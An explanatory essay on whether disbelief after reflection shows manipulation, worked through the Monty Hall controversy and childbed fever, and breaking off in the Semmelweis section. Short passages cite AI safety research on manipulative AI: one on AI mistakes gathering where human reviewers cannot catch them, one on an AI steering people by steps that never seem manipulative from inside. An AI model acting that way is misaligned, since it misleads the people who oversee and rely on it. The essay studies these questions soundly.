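# Why disbelief does not prove manipulation: surprising truths and reflection tests

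## What is a reflection test of manipulation, and what would count against it?

A reflection test is a rule for telling manipulation apart from honest persuasion. It counts an argument or message as manipulation if the recipient would, after careful thought, reject its conclusion or disown its influence. Someone who buys a time-share after a four-hour sales pitch and wonders the next morning why he did it has some grounds for thinking that the pitch bypassed his judgment, and the test makes that kind of second thought the criterion.

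Careful people also reject things that are true. Many rejected the right answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about three doors and a prize. Nineteenth-century doctors rejected evidence that hands and water spread disease, and geologists resisted continental drift for about half a century. If strong and lasting disbelief proved manipulation, the arguments in all these cases would have been manipulative, and they were not. How strongly these cases count against a reflection test depends on its rule, and several different rules are called reflection tests.

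### Fooling a machine and fooling a person

Being fooled is fairly easy to define for machines. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, and an adversarial example is an input designed to make such a program go wrong. Often the designer alters a picture so slightly that no one can see the change, and the program labels a school bus an ostrich, for example. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) asked whether such pictures also fool people. They first had to clarify the definition, because many readers take an adversarial example to be a picture on which the machine and a human disagree. Under that definition, nobody could make one for a human, since human judgment cannot differ from itself.

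So they defined it by a mistake. Some questions have a clear right answer whatever a hurried person guesses, such as whether a number is prime. For pictures, they used the label people had given the original image as the right answer, and they kept the alterations small enough that a viewer with no time limit would still see the same animal. Then 38 volunteers saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had to choose between two options such as cat and dog. The alterations influenced their choices.

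This experiment already uses a reflection test, because it gives untimed judgments priority over quick ones. That works for cats and dogs because a person with enough time can tell them apart, and the unaltered photograph can settle any dispute.

Most contested judgments can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a scheme in which AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and assumes that the judge errs on at most a small fraction of questions. One reader asked how anyone could measure that fraction when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that in some cases teams with more expertise and time give more accurate answers, so answers reached with more thought can partly stand in for the known ones when estimating the fraction.

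A reflection test generalises that move. An exploit is an input that changes a person's judgment by using a weakness in how they judge, and not by giving them good reason. Exploits are hard to spot directly, because someone has to say what the weakness was and why the reasons were bad. The test checks for a symptom instead, which is that the person rejects the conclusion when they use their own better judgment.

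A reflection test is attractive partly because no outsider has to decide what the person ought to think. Philosophical theories of autonomy often work in a similar way. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, describes a family of theories on which an action is autonomous if the agent endorses the desire that moved them, whether by wanting to have it, taking it to be a reason, or at least not feeling alienated from it. She argues that all such theories have trouble with certain kinds of agent, and distinguishes two forms of endorsement to deal with them. Manipulation of belief raises an extra problem because a smoker who disowns a craving arguably helps make it foreign to him, but disowning a theorem does not affect whether it is true.

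### Four rules under one name

For example, a friend tells Ana that 0.999…, with the nines running on forever, equals 1. The friend explains that any positive gap between the two would have to be smaller than a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth, and so on without end, and no positive number is that small. The claim is true and the reason is good, but Ana thinks the claim is nonsense.

The simplest reflection test depends only on the person's verdict after thinking it over. If Ana considers her friend's argument that 0.999… equals 1 for an evening and still believes the number is slightly less than 1, the argument counts as manipulation under this test.

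Another rule is to call an argument manipulative if it feels like a trick. Ana, for example, can't find the bad step but is sure there is one, and she feels tricked. People who feel tricked by an argument usually reject its claim too, but not always. Ana might reject the claim because she thinks her friend is merely mistaken, and a man whose wife hid his cigarettes may feel tricked into quitting and still be glad he quit. The feeling is also unreliable. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, observes that people tend to call an exchange "counsel" when it seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad. If he is right, a sense of trickery may reflect little more than dislike of the argument's conclusion.

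A stricter rule counts disbelief against an argument only if it lasts after Ana has slept on it, looked it up, and argued with her friend again in the spring. This protects sound arguments whose audience just needed a week to accept them. The historical cases challenge this rule the most, because the doubters in medicine and geology had years to reflect and heard plenty of argument.

The remaining rule depends on what Ana would conclude with unlimited time, full information and no errors of reasoning. This is idealised reflection, as opposed to actual reflection, which is the thinking real people do with the time, knowledge and temper they have. Anyone can in principle observe Ana's actual verdict, her feeling of being tricked and the persistence of her doubt, but nobody can observe what her ideal self would conclude. Under the idealised rule, her friend did not manipulate her, because a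 flawless reasoner would accept the argument about the gap. But the only way to know that is to know the mathematics already, and someone who shares Ana's doubts will confidently predict that her ideal self would share them too.

### The counterexample in steps

A surprising truth is a true claim, offered with good reasons, that careful people reject because it clashes with what they believe. The argument from surprising truths against the test runs like this:

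1. The claim is true.
2. The reasons offered for it are good.
3. Nobody is deceiving the audience or pressing on a weakness in how they judge.
4. Careful people hear the reasons, think about them, and still reject the claim.
5. By step 4, the input counts as an exploit under the reflection test.
6. By steps 2 and 3, it is not an exploit.
7. So rejection after careful thought is not sufficient for an exploit.

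Let R mean "the person rejects the input after careful thought" and E mean "the input is an exploit". Disbelief proves manipulation only if R → E always holds. A surprising truth that the person rejects after careful thought is a case of R and not-E. One such case refutes the universal rule, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

Each of the early steps is necessary. Truth alone is not enough, because true statements can manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Good reasons are not enough either if they are mixed with other kinds of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames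 the client about her body in the same session. A client who later disowns the coach's influence has a point, even though exercise is good for her.

Step 1 needs support that does not come from the audience. If the only evidence for a claim were that people eventually accepted it, a defender of the test could reply that reflection had reached the right verdict, only slowly. An external check, such as a count, an experiment or a machine-checked proof, rules out this reply because it settles the claim without relying on anyone's sense of its plausibility. The reasons must also have been good when people heard them, which is a separate requirement and, in historical cases, harder to establish. A true claim can start out with weak support, and people who reject it at that stage have done nothing wrong.

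The test can fail in two directions, and surprising truths bear on only one of them.

| | The person rejects it after thought | The person accepts it after thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploit** | The test works: a regretted sales pitch | Miss: brainwashing that the victim approves of |
| **Sound input** | False alarm: 0.999… = 1, as Ana hears it | The test works: ordinary good advice |

Every surprising truth belongs in the lower left cell, so examples like Monty Hall can't show that anything belongs in the upper right, where manipulation survives reflection. Victims might still recognize every real exploit if they thought hard enough. A separate reason to doubt that comes from *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper on using AI systems to do safety research. It argues that when training rewards work that gets past human reviewers, the remaining mistakes gather where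 reviewers are least likely to catch them. Reviewers could miss an input built to survive reflection in the same way, and this would be a concern even if nobody had ever doubted a true theorem.

Disbelief could still be fairly good evidence of manipulation, even though it isn't proof. How good depends on how many of the rejected claims in circulation are true, and a counterexample can't show how many are.

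### Can an argument exploit someone it never persuaded?

An obvious reply is that the doubters never changed their minds, whereas an exploit by definition changes a person's judgment. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes the same condition. It counts something as manipulation only if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the system has bypassed their deliberation, put them in a faulty mental state or placed them under pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an attempt at manipulation as successful only if a human changes their view. A person who heard the right answer to a puzzle and scoffed at it has not changed their view, so the test does not apply and there is no false alarm.

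The reply is right about past cases, since someone who never changed their mind has lost nothing to a manipulator. But people also use the test to decide whether to accept an argument they are still considering, before they have changed their mind. Ana reasons that if she came to believe her friend, she would reject the belief on later reflection, so whatever is pulling her towards the claim must be a trick and she should resist it. Because of the test, she rejects a true claim. A failed attempt at manipulation can matter for other reasons too. Akbulut and colleagues treat the process of manipulation as a harm, whatever its outcome, and measure how often a system attempts it.

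Defenders of the test can't easily give up judging an influence before it happens. Byrnes remarks in a footnote that the judgment should come beforehand, since a brainwashed person is by definition very happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. One commenter under his post imagined an AI system with a fondness for pink ponies, which might steer the commenter by steps that would never seem like manipulation from inside the scenario but look alarming from outside it. Another, less troubled, answered that a person whom an honest and correctable system talks into ponies probably likes ponies. Whoever is right, judging beforehand gives the test a better chance of catching brainwashing, but the test may then also wrongly flag surprising truths that no one yet accepts.

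The reply also doesn't apply to people who accept a proof and later slide back. Suppose Ana follows the argument at the kitchen table and agrees that 0.999… equals 1. By the next morning 0.999… looks smaller than 1 again, and she decides that her friend confused her. Her judgment changed and on reflection she disowns the change, which fully satisfies the backward-looking test. Carroll and colleagues suggest a similar test for recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Users would be asked whether they approve of a change in themselves after it has happened. Carroll and colleagues like the idea because it relies on what users explicitly say they want, though they concede that it would not entirely avoid value judgments. Ana would answer no to such a survey, which would add a false alarm to the data.

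### Measuring against unlimited time

Byrnes arrives at his version of the idealised rule while looking for a principled line between counsel, which changes people's goals in good ways, and manipulation, which changes them in bad ones. He starts from a cruder proposal by Max Harms, a writer on AI safety, who would compare a person's values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing, and penalise the AI for any difference. Harms presents this as a stopgap and admits that it would discourage the AI from even chatting about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is worse, because plain factual information also changes what people want. Carroll and colleagues make a related objection to using a person's starting point as the standard. They point out that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are improvements, as when a news service keeps someone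 informed. A test that treats any change as a sign of manipulation would therefore flag a surprising truth whenever it changed the person's mind.

Byrnes considers an alternative baseline, which is what the person would eventually figure out alone, given infinite time and good circumstances for reflection. An AI that pushes the person away from that conclusion is manipulating them, and one that pushes them towards it is providing counsel. By this measure Ana's friend is giving counsel however much Ana dislikes it, so the baseline handles the simplest surprising truths correctly. But it looks only at the direction of the push, so it would also count as counsel a lie that happened to lead someone to a true conclusion, which is an error under the definition of an exploit.

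Byrnes raises several doubts, which he says are real questions he has not thought much about. He wonders whether such reflection has a well-defined result, and points to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work on idealised values. A person with infinite time might go crazy, and it is unclear what result to use in that case. Even if there is a definite result, people might not be happy with it. He also asks whether an AI that steered by this baseline would stop being corrigible, meaning that it would no longer accept correction from the people in charge of it, and whether the proposal defines manipulation or just gives the AI a different and more ambitious goal. He sets the idea aside for his own purposes because he has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motive.

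He also asks what fraction of the population would converge on true beliefs under ideal reflection, which bears directly on surprising truths. If some people would not, then some true, well-supported claims would push them away from where their own thinking would have ended, and would again count as manipulation. This is hard to imagine for arithmetic, but easier for a person whose other convictions are firm enough to distort whatever evidence comes in, since unlimited time would only give them more opportunity to distort it. Stipulating that the ideal reasoner makes no errors rules this out, but then the result depends mostly on the stipulation and little on the person's own point of view.

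### Defining manipulation by its means

Other accounts define manipulation by how the influence works, not by the listener's eventual verdict. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They call it manipulative if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This approach remains common. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, often covertly. Under these definitions, Ana's friend has offered a sound reason and Ana's disgust doesn't affect whether she was manipulated, so the counterexample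 from surprising truths doesn't apply.

Some of them do retain a trace of reflection. Akbulut and colleagues write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence "withstands their rational scrutiny", where "their" refers to the person being persuaded. Ana scrutinized her friend's argument honestly, and it did not withstand her scrutiny. This shows only that her friend's attempt at rational persuasion failed, not that the friend was attempting something else.

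But means-based definitions also wrongly include some cases and miss others. El-Sayed and colleagues say the distinction is hard to sustain in practice because many conversations, like the fitness coach's, contain both kinds of influence. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may include jokes, emotional stories and graphic warnings about smoking, and they accept some of this breadth because they would rather know about such behaviour than overlook it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds gaps in the usual criteria. Influence need not be hidden to be manipulative. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate without seeming to bypass anyone's reason, while believing what someone tells you involves no conscious weighing of reasons but is still unlikely to be manipulation.

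The problem with surprising truths can return even when researchers turn a definition of manipulation by its means into a checklist. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in AI systems, has rules for detecting fifteen strategies. One of them, "doubling down", applies when a user points out an error or directly challenges the system's view, and the system plans in its private reasoning not to compromise and then refuses to acknowledge the limitations of its position. This describes a bully well, but it could also fit a patient explainer who is right that 0.999… equals 1 and has nothing to concede. To tell the two apart, someone has to judge whether the position has the flaw the user claims to see in it. The user's certainty doesn't settle this, since the people who wrote in to reject the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem were also quite sure it was wrong.

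## Why did so many careful people reject the right answer to the Monty Hall problem?

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks a door, say door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door, say door 3, and reveals a goat. He then asks whether she wants to switch to door 2.

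The contestant should swap, because swapping wins the car two times in three and staying wins it one time in three. Most people who meet the puzzle think swapping makes no difference, and thousands once wrote letters saying so. The puzzle is a cleaner example of a surprising truth than those from the history of medicine or geology, because anyone can check the answer by playing the game a few hundred times with three cups and a penny.

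### The three cases and Bayes' rule

The right answer depends on rules that the story only partly states. The car is placed at random. Whichever door the contestant picks, the host must open a different one, reveal a goat, and offer the swap. If both of the other doors hide goats, he chooses between them at random.

Under these rules there are three cases. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1 (any other pick only changes the labels).

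| The car is behind | The host opens | Staying | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

The cases are equally likely, so staying wins in one of the three and swapping wins in two. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, work through all three starting doors and get the same count each time. Swapping wins in the last two rows because the contestant has picked a goat, so the host may open only one door, and the door he leaves shut has the car.

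Some people find a shorter argument easier. A contestant who has decided never to swap might as well not have the option, so her chance of winning is one in three. The Straight Dope's *On Let's Make a Deal, you pick Door #1* printed this argument as a reader's correction, because the newspaper column's writer had agreed that the odds were even. Vazsonyi (2003), in *Which Door has the Cadillac?*, imagines bringing a friend along. You always stay and your friend always swaps, so exactly one of you wins each game. You win a third of the games, so your friend wins the other two thirds.

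Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, then divides by the sum of these products. Here the evidence is that the host opens door 3 after the contestant has picked door 1. Each door starts with a 1/3 chance of hiding the prize.

- If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, so he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. The product is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
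- If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, with probability 1. The product is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
- If the car is behind door 3, he can't open it, so the probability is 0 and so is the product.

The products add up to 1/2, and dividing each by that total gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2. The host's move had a 1/2 chance overall and the same chance if the car was behind door 1, so the probability of door 1 stays at 1/3. If the car was behind door 2, the move was certain, which is twice its overall chance, so the probability of door 2 doubles.

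The coin toss matters less than the other rules. Suppose that a host with a free choice opens door 3 with some other probability q. Once he has opened door 3, the chance that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This reaches its maximum of 1/2 if he always prefers door 3, so swapping never lowers the contestant's chance of winning. Over many games, swapping still wins two times in three.

### Ten thousand letters

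Experts disagreed about the puzzle before the public heard of it. According to *Monty Hall and the ‘Leibniz Illusion’*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, the biostatistician Steve Selvin posed and solved the puzzle in a 1975 letter to *The American Statistician*. Several of his colleagues disputed the solution, and he sent a second letter with a formal proof.

On 9 September 1990 the puzzle reached millions of readers through *Parade*, an American weekly magazine. A reader from Maryland had sent it to Marilyn vos Savant, whose "Ask Marilyn" column carried a weekly reminder that Guinness had listed her for the highest IQ. She told him to switch. *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) reproduces her illustration. Suppose there are a million doors and you pick the first. The host, who knows where the prize is and always avoids it, opens all the others except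 number 777,777. Almost anyone would switch to that door.

Marilyn vos Savant later estimated that she received 10,000 letters. Tierney (1991), in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a front-page *New York Times* story, put the number of critical letters signed by people with PhDs at close to 1,000. Weiner (1995), in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*, quotes her tally that 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities were against her. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, asked her to help with the public's poor mathematical skills by confessing her error. E. Ray Bobo of Georgetown University wrote, "How many irate mathematicians are needed to get you to change your mind?" Everett Harman of the U.S. Army Research Institute argued, in a letter that Posner quotes, that the country would be in trouble if so many people with doctorates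 were wrong.

Marilyn vos Savant's percentages describe the letters she received, and readers who thought she was wrong had more reason to write than those who agreed. Her readers as a whole may have been more evenly divided. But psychologists' experiments on the puzzle, which don't depend on who chooses to write in, also find that large majorities get it wrong.

Vos Savant defended her answer in three more columns, the last in July 1991. In December 1990 she compared the game to a shell game and printed a grid of all the outcomes, but the replies got ruder. In February 1991 she tried to explain why the odds feel even. Suppose a flying saucer lands on the stage after the host has opened his door, and a little green woman steps out and has to guess between the two closed doors. Her chance is one in two because she doesn't know which door the contestant chose and which one the host left shut.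 "Fifty-fifty" is therefore the correct answer for her, but the critics were applying it to the contestant, who does know.

In the same column she asked mathematics teachers to have their classes play the game 400 times, 200 staying and 200 swapping. Tierney mentions tests in more than 1,000 schools, and Chance puts the number of students at up to 50,000. Almost all of the classes found that swapping doubled the chance of winning. One student wrote, "I thought it was impossible, but you were right!" Abakcus, a mathematics website, reports that over the next two years agreement with vos Savant rose from 8% to 56% among general readers and from 35% to 71% among academics. The starting figures are the shares that remain after subtracting the letters that disagreed with her, which suggests that the later figures also come from her mail and should be treated with the same caution. If they are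 even roughly right, more than a quarter of the academics still disagreed after a nationwide demonstration. Sachs wrote to her again to concede, and told Tierney that the episode had been an intense professional embarrassment.

A defender of reflection tests could object that these people had not reflected. A letter to a magazine takes ten minutes, and vos Savant thought her critics had never got past a first impression. That probably explains many of the first letters. It is less convincing for people who wrote after the December column, which gave the full grid of outcomes, and it doesn't fit Selvin's colleagues at all. Vos Savant had offered several good arguments by February 1991, but the letters kept coming. People changed their minds when students counted, which gave them an external check that thinking harder does not provide.

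### Paul Erdős wants a reason

The best-known doubter was Paul Erdős, one of the most famous mathematicians of the twentieth century and an authority on probability, though he never wrote to *Parade*. The story of his resistance comes from his friend Andrew Vazsonyi, a mathematician who taught decision analysis and told the story more than once.

Vazsonyi (1999), in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, recalls telling Erdős the Monty Hall problem and its answer when Erdős visited his home in 1995. Vazsonyi expected to move on to the next subject, but Erdős said the answer was impossible because swapping should make no difference. Vazsonyi showed him a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every choice or chance event so that the reader can add up the probabilities of the winning branches. This didn't convince Erdős, who asked for a straightforward explanation. Vazsonyi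 had none and told him to go and listen to his music. An hour later Erdős came back, irritated that nobody would tell him why he should swap. As a last resort, Vazsonyi ran a computer simulation of 100,000 games, and the contestant who stayed lost about two thirds of them.

The two versions differ on how far the simulation convinced Erdős. In the 1999 column, he was only "reluctantly convinced" and objected that he still did not understand the reason. In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes’ Theorem*, Vazsonyi writes that the program convinced him. In both, Erdős telephoned a few days later to say that Ron Graham, a mathematician at AT&T, had explained it and he now understood. Vazsonyi could not follow Graham's explanation.

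Both accounts come from one man's memory, but they agree on the refusal, the failed diagram, the simulation and the phone call. Erdős held out for days at most, while asking for something his friend couldn't supply, so the accounts don't support the legend of a genius who would not accept a proof. His resistance is a problem for any version of the reflection test that relies on a person's verdict after an evening's thought, but much less of a problem for one that allows more time.

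When a relative put the puzzle to Vazsonyi on a beach, he too first thought that swapping made no difference. He worked out the tree while driving home and got 2/3, but didn't believe it until he had checked it on paper. In 2003, after readers had complained that his tree was no explanation, he admitted in his second column on the puzzle that he had never really had an insight into it and had just trusted the result. So by his own later account, he didn't understand the right answer either on the evening he defended it to Erdős, but he had good reason to trust his calculation.

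People are often comfortable accepting facts they cannot prove. Vazsonyi points out that plenty of people know that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 feet has a hypotenuse of 5 feet, but almost none of them could prove it and nobody gets upset. The Monty Hall problem upsets people, presumably because they already have their own answer, which is wrong.

### Learning to swap without learning why

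Saenen and colleagues reviewed 26 articles on the puzzle published between 2000 and early 2018. In an older comparison across cultures by the psychologist Donald Granberg, 79% to 87% of people stayed with their first door. Most people also believe that the two remaining doors are equally good.

That belief doesn't explain why they stay, because someone who thinks the odds are even should be indifferent. Regret seems to explain it, since people expect to feel worse if they swap and lose than if they stay and lose. In an experiment by Stibel and colleagues, more people swapped when a computer made the first pick for them. Petrocelli and Harris found that players who had finished many rounds overestimated how often they had swapped and lost. Many players are reluctant to swap even when there is no probability puzzle to solve. Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson (2015), in *Reasoning and choice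 in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, describe a version "for dummies" in which the host opens no doors and offers the player both of the other doors in exchange for her one. Players took the trade only 58% of the time, compared with 41% in the ordinary game.

In most studies where people played many rounds, they chose to swap more often as they went on. No group in any many-round study swapped 100% of the time, although that is the best policy and a very simple one. Granberg did notice some individuals who ended up swapping every time. Many players seem to swap about as often as they have seen swapping win. If swapping wins two thirds of the time and they swap in two thirds of the rounds, they win 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of their games, whereas always swapping would win 2/3. Pigeons in one experiment did better than people, though a later experiment found the two species about equal.

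Understanding lags much further behind. Experienced players rarely gave the right probabilities when researchers asked for them. Tubau and colleagues report a study in which 17 people played about 250 rounds each. Only one could describe the best strategy, and that person showed no clear sign of knowing why it worked. In an experiment by Tubau and Alonso, some participants noticed that swapping won more often, but they typically still expected the two doors to be equally good and concluded that the computer program was biased in favour of swapping.

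The players had a fair game with accurate feedback that was pushing them towards a true conclusion, but on reflection they decided that somebody had rigged the game. A reflection test that relied on their verdict would raise a false alarm by classifying the feedback as an exploit.

The reflection test is also hard to apply because people can act on an answer without understanding it, and the result can depend on which of the two is tested. A player might follow the advice to swap every time while still thinking the odds are even. Another might believe the correct odds after seeing a simulation, as Erdős did for a few days, without understanding why they are correct. Someone in that position, asked whether he endorses the way he came to believe the answer, might fairly say that he isn't sure.

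The right kind of explanation can help people solve the problem. Krauss and Wang gave people the standard puzzle and found that none of them could produce a correct mathematical solution. After training that put the puzzle in terms of counts, or that taught people to picture the possible cases, they did better on two related problems. Burns and Wieth used a version in which a contestant bets on one of three boxers, the other two fight, and she may then move her bet to the winner. More people switched, probably because it is easier to see that winning a fight is evidence for a boxer than that staying closed is evidence for a door. DiBattista gave students five weeks with an interactive program that kept score and explained the host's behaviour, and afterwards they could often justify swapping in a version with six doors. Vazsonyi, who explained the problem to people one at a time, had less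 success and wrote that he had never seen a single explanation that convinced many.

### The pull of equal chances

People answer one half because of what psychologists call the equiprobability bias, a tendency to treat the possible outcomes of a chance event as equally likely because chance is involved. They divide one prize by the two remaining doors and ignore how those doors came to be left. The psychologist Ruma Falk, writing at the height of the controversy over vos Savant's column, noticed that the critics held this view "as if there is intrinsic certainty to that belief". When Stibel and colleagues raised the number of boxes to 100 and opened 98 of them, even people who chose to swap mostly said the last two boxes were equally likely to hold the prize.

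Chance's article traces the habit to children learning about randomness from dice, coins and shuffled cards, which people design to be fair. That seems plausible, though Falk herself concluded that nobody fully understood the roots of the belief. Counting cases works very well for dice, and only people who have learned the method can misapply it.

This suggests that schooling might make the error worse, and some evidence supports that. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2014), in *The Equiprobability Bias in the Monty Hall Dilemma*, cite two findings. De Neys gave the puzzle to teenagers, and the oldest most often answered that the chances were equal, while the youngest more often chose to swap. Morsanyi and colleagues found that the bias toward equal chances increased with formal education in statistics.

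Their own experiment tested three age groups, 289 students in all, after they had dropped those who already knew the puzzle. An experimenter hid a toy under one of 3, 10 or 50 cups. One student named a cup, the experimenter took away all but one of the others, and each student privately decided whether to stay or swap. The students in each group of five took turns naming the cup, so that regret over one's own choice would play a smaller part. These are the average numbers of swaps in ten rounds:

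| Number of cups | Primary school (about 10) | Secondary school (about 15) | University (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.52 | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 5.82 | 6.55 | 7.71 |
| 50 | 8.79 | 9.05 | 9.10 |

University students swapped less often than younger students in the classic three-cup game, but more often when there were ten cups. Age had no significant effect on its own, but it interacted with the number of cups. Afterwards the researchers asked each student for the best strategy and the chances of winning by staying and by swapping. For the three-cup game, 0% of primary school students, 3.3% of secondary school students and 10% of university students got all three answers right. So the university students played the three-cup game worse than the younger students, even though slightly more of them understood it.

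The claim that the bias grows with education is weaker than it sounds. In their 2018 review, Saenen and colleagues say that there are too few studies of age to settle the matter, and they leave out De Neys's study of teenagers because it appeared as a book chapter without peer review. They also report that people with stronger mathematical skills do better on the puzzle. Both findings can be true if people learn to count cases from a little statistics and learn when not to only with further study. The evidence does show that training doesn't reliably prevent the error. In 1959 Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for *Scientific American*, remarked of an earlier version of the problem that experts blunder more easily in probability than in any other branch of mathematics.

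### Were the critics answering a different question?

There is a reasonable objection to using the letters as an example. The reader's question described a single game in which the host, who knew what was behind the doors, opened one with a goat and offered a swap, but it didn't say that he had to do either. Herb Weiner, a critic who accepts vos Savant's arithmetic, says she should not have assumed that the host makes the same offer to every contestant. MathPages' *What's the Deal?* goes further, arguing that no real game show would bind its host in this way.

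If the host instead opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, the same calculation gives a different answer. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 2, the probability is also 1/2, since he could just as easily have opened door 2 and revealed the car. If it is behind door 3, he can't reveal a goat there, so the probability is 0. Multiplying each by the door's 1/3 prior probability gives 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car and swapping makes no difference.

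If the host instead opens a door and offers the swap only to contestants who have picked the car, swapping always loses. A contestant who picked door 1 would get the offer only if the car were behind door 1.

| The host's rule | Chance he opens door 3, shows a goat and offers the swap, if the car is behind door 1, 2, 3 | Swapping wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat and offers the swap | 1/2, 1, 0 | 2/3 |
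| Opens one of the other doors at random | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| Offers the swap only if the first choice was right | 1/2, 0, 0 | 0 |

A host could also fall in between, always making the offer to contestants who picked the car and making it to a fraction b of those who picked a goat. Swapping then wins with probability 2b/(1 + 2b), which is better than even when b is above one half. The right answer can be anything from 0 to 2/3, depending on what the contestant believes about the host.

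In July 1991 Tierney went to Monty Hall's house and played the game with him at the dining room table. Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by swapping, and Hall agreed that vos Savant was right. Then Hall read her column again and asked for more rounds. He offered Tierney thousands of dollars not to swap, eventually raising the offer to $5,000. Tierney took the increases as a sign that the car was behind the other door, swapped, and got a goat. Hall won the next eight rounds by opening the contestant's door at once whenever it hid a goat, and offering the swap only when it hid the car.

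That performance was an exploit, and it worked because Tierney had learned the right answer to the puzzle. Vos Savant's advice to swap was good, but Hall used the same advice to trick him. Someone uneasy about swapping would have felt the same unease in both cases, and it would have helped them only against Hall.

So the objection is correct about the wording. Gardner told Tierney that the problem isn't well formed unless the host must open an empty door and offer the swap. Persi Diaconis, a former magician who was then a professor of statistics at Harvard, said that, strictly, nobody could answer it without knowing the host's motivation. Vos Savant conceded the ambiguity but called the missing rule a minor assumption that her later columns should have made obvious. Tierney reports that on the television show Hall was free to withhold the swap and usually did, so regular viewers had extra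 reason to wonder about the rules. Chance's reply to the objection, that most readers knew the show and found the rules perfectly clear, therefore doesn't work.

But the objection only excuses critics who were thinking of a different host, and few seem to have been. A critic worried about a scheming host would have said that the question had no definite answer, or that swapping was dangerous. Instead, the critics said one half, with total confidence. That is the right figure for a host who opens a door at random, but vos Savant's first answer had said that the host always avoids the prize. Sachs argued in his letter that once one door turns out to be a loser, neither of the other two has any reason to be more likely, so each must have a chance of 1/2. This reasoning has nothing to do with the host. He accepted the game vos Savant was describing and got it wrong. When he found out, he apologised,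 though he could have pleaded the ambiguity.

Vos Savant said that her critics never raised the point about the host. That can't be quite true, because Weiner says he wrote to her with exactly this complaint and assumes his letter got lost in the pile. Nobody knows how many others did the same. Posner quotes from eleven of the hostile letters that she printed in the first two follow-up columns, and none of those passages mentions the host's freedom to act as he likes. She chose which letters to print and Posner shortened them, so this is only suggestive. The later letters are stronger evidence, because the December column had already given readers a grid of every outcome under her rules, and the letter writers still told her to find a textbook.

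The laboratory results are independent of the letters. In a repeated game, the host, or a computer playing the host, reveals a loser and offers the swap in every round, so players have no reason to suspect a trick. After dozens of rounds under this fixed rule, most players still gave the wrong odds. Saenen and colleagues list forgetting about the host's knowledge among the causes of error, and experiments that draw attention to it raise the number who swap. But overlooking the host's rule is a mistake about the puzzle the contestant was given, so she can't claim to have been solving a different one.

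## Why did doctors reject evidence that hands and water spread disease?

Anyone who doubted the Monty Hall answer could check it by playing the game and counting the results, but doctors in the 1840s had no quick way to find out why so many women died of childbed fever, an infection of the blood that follows childbirth. Ignaz Semmelweis, a young Hungarian doctor in Vienna, concluded that he and his colleagues were carrying the disease to their patients on their hands. Deaths in his clinic fell to a fraction of their old level after he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution, yet most of the profession rejected his explanation.

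Some doctors were prejudiced, as in the familiar story, but Semmelweis also asked them to accept a false theory along with a true discovery, and the first evidence they saw was weaker than it looks today.

### Two clinics in one hospital

Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From October 1840, male medical students trained in one and female midwifery students in the other. A patient went to whichever clinic was admitting that day. Admissions switched between the clinics at four in the afternoon, and the medical students' clinic admitted patients on one extra day a week.

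Semmelweis became assistant in the doctors' clinic in 1846 and presented the hospital's records in a book published in 1861, reprinted in part as *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (Semmelweis, 2008). From 1841 to 1846, 9.9% of patients died in the doctors' clinic and 3.9% in the midwives' clinic. The true gap was probably wider, because in bad months the doctors' clinic sent its sick women to other wards, which recorded their deaths. In 1839, when both clinics still trained both doctors and midwives, the rates had been 5.4% and 4.5%.

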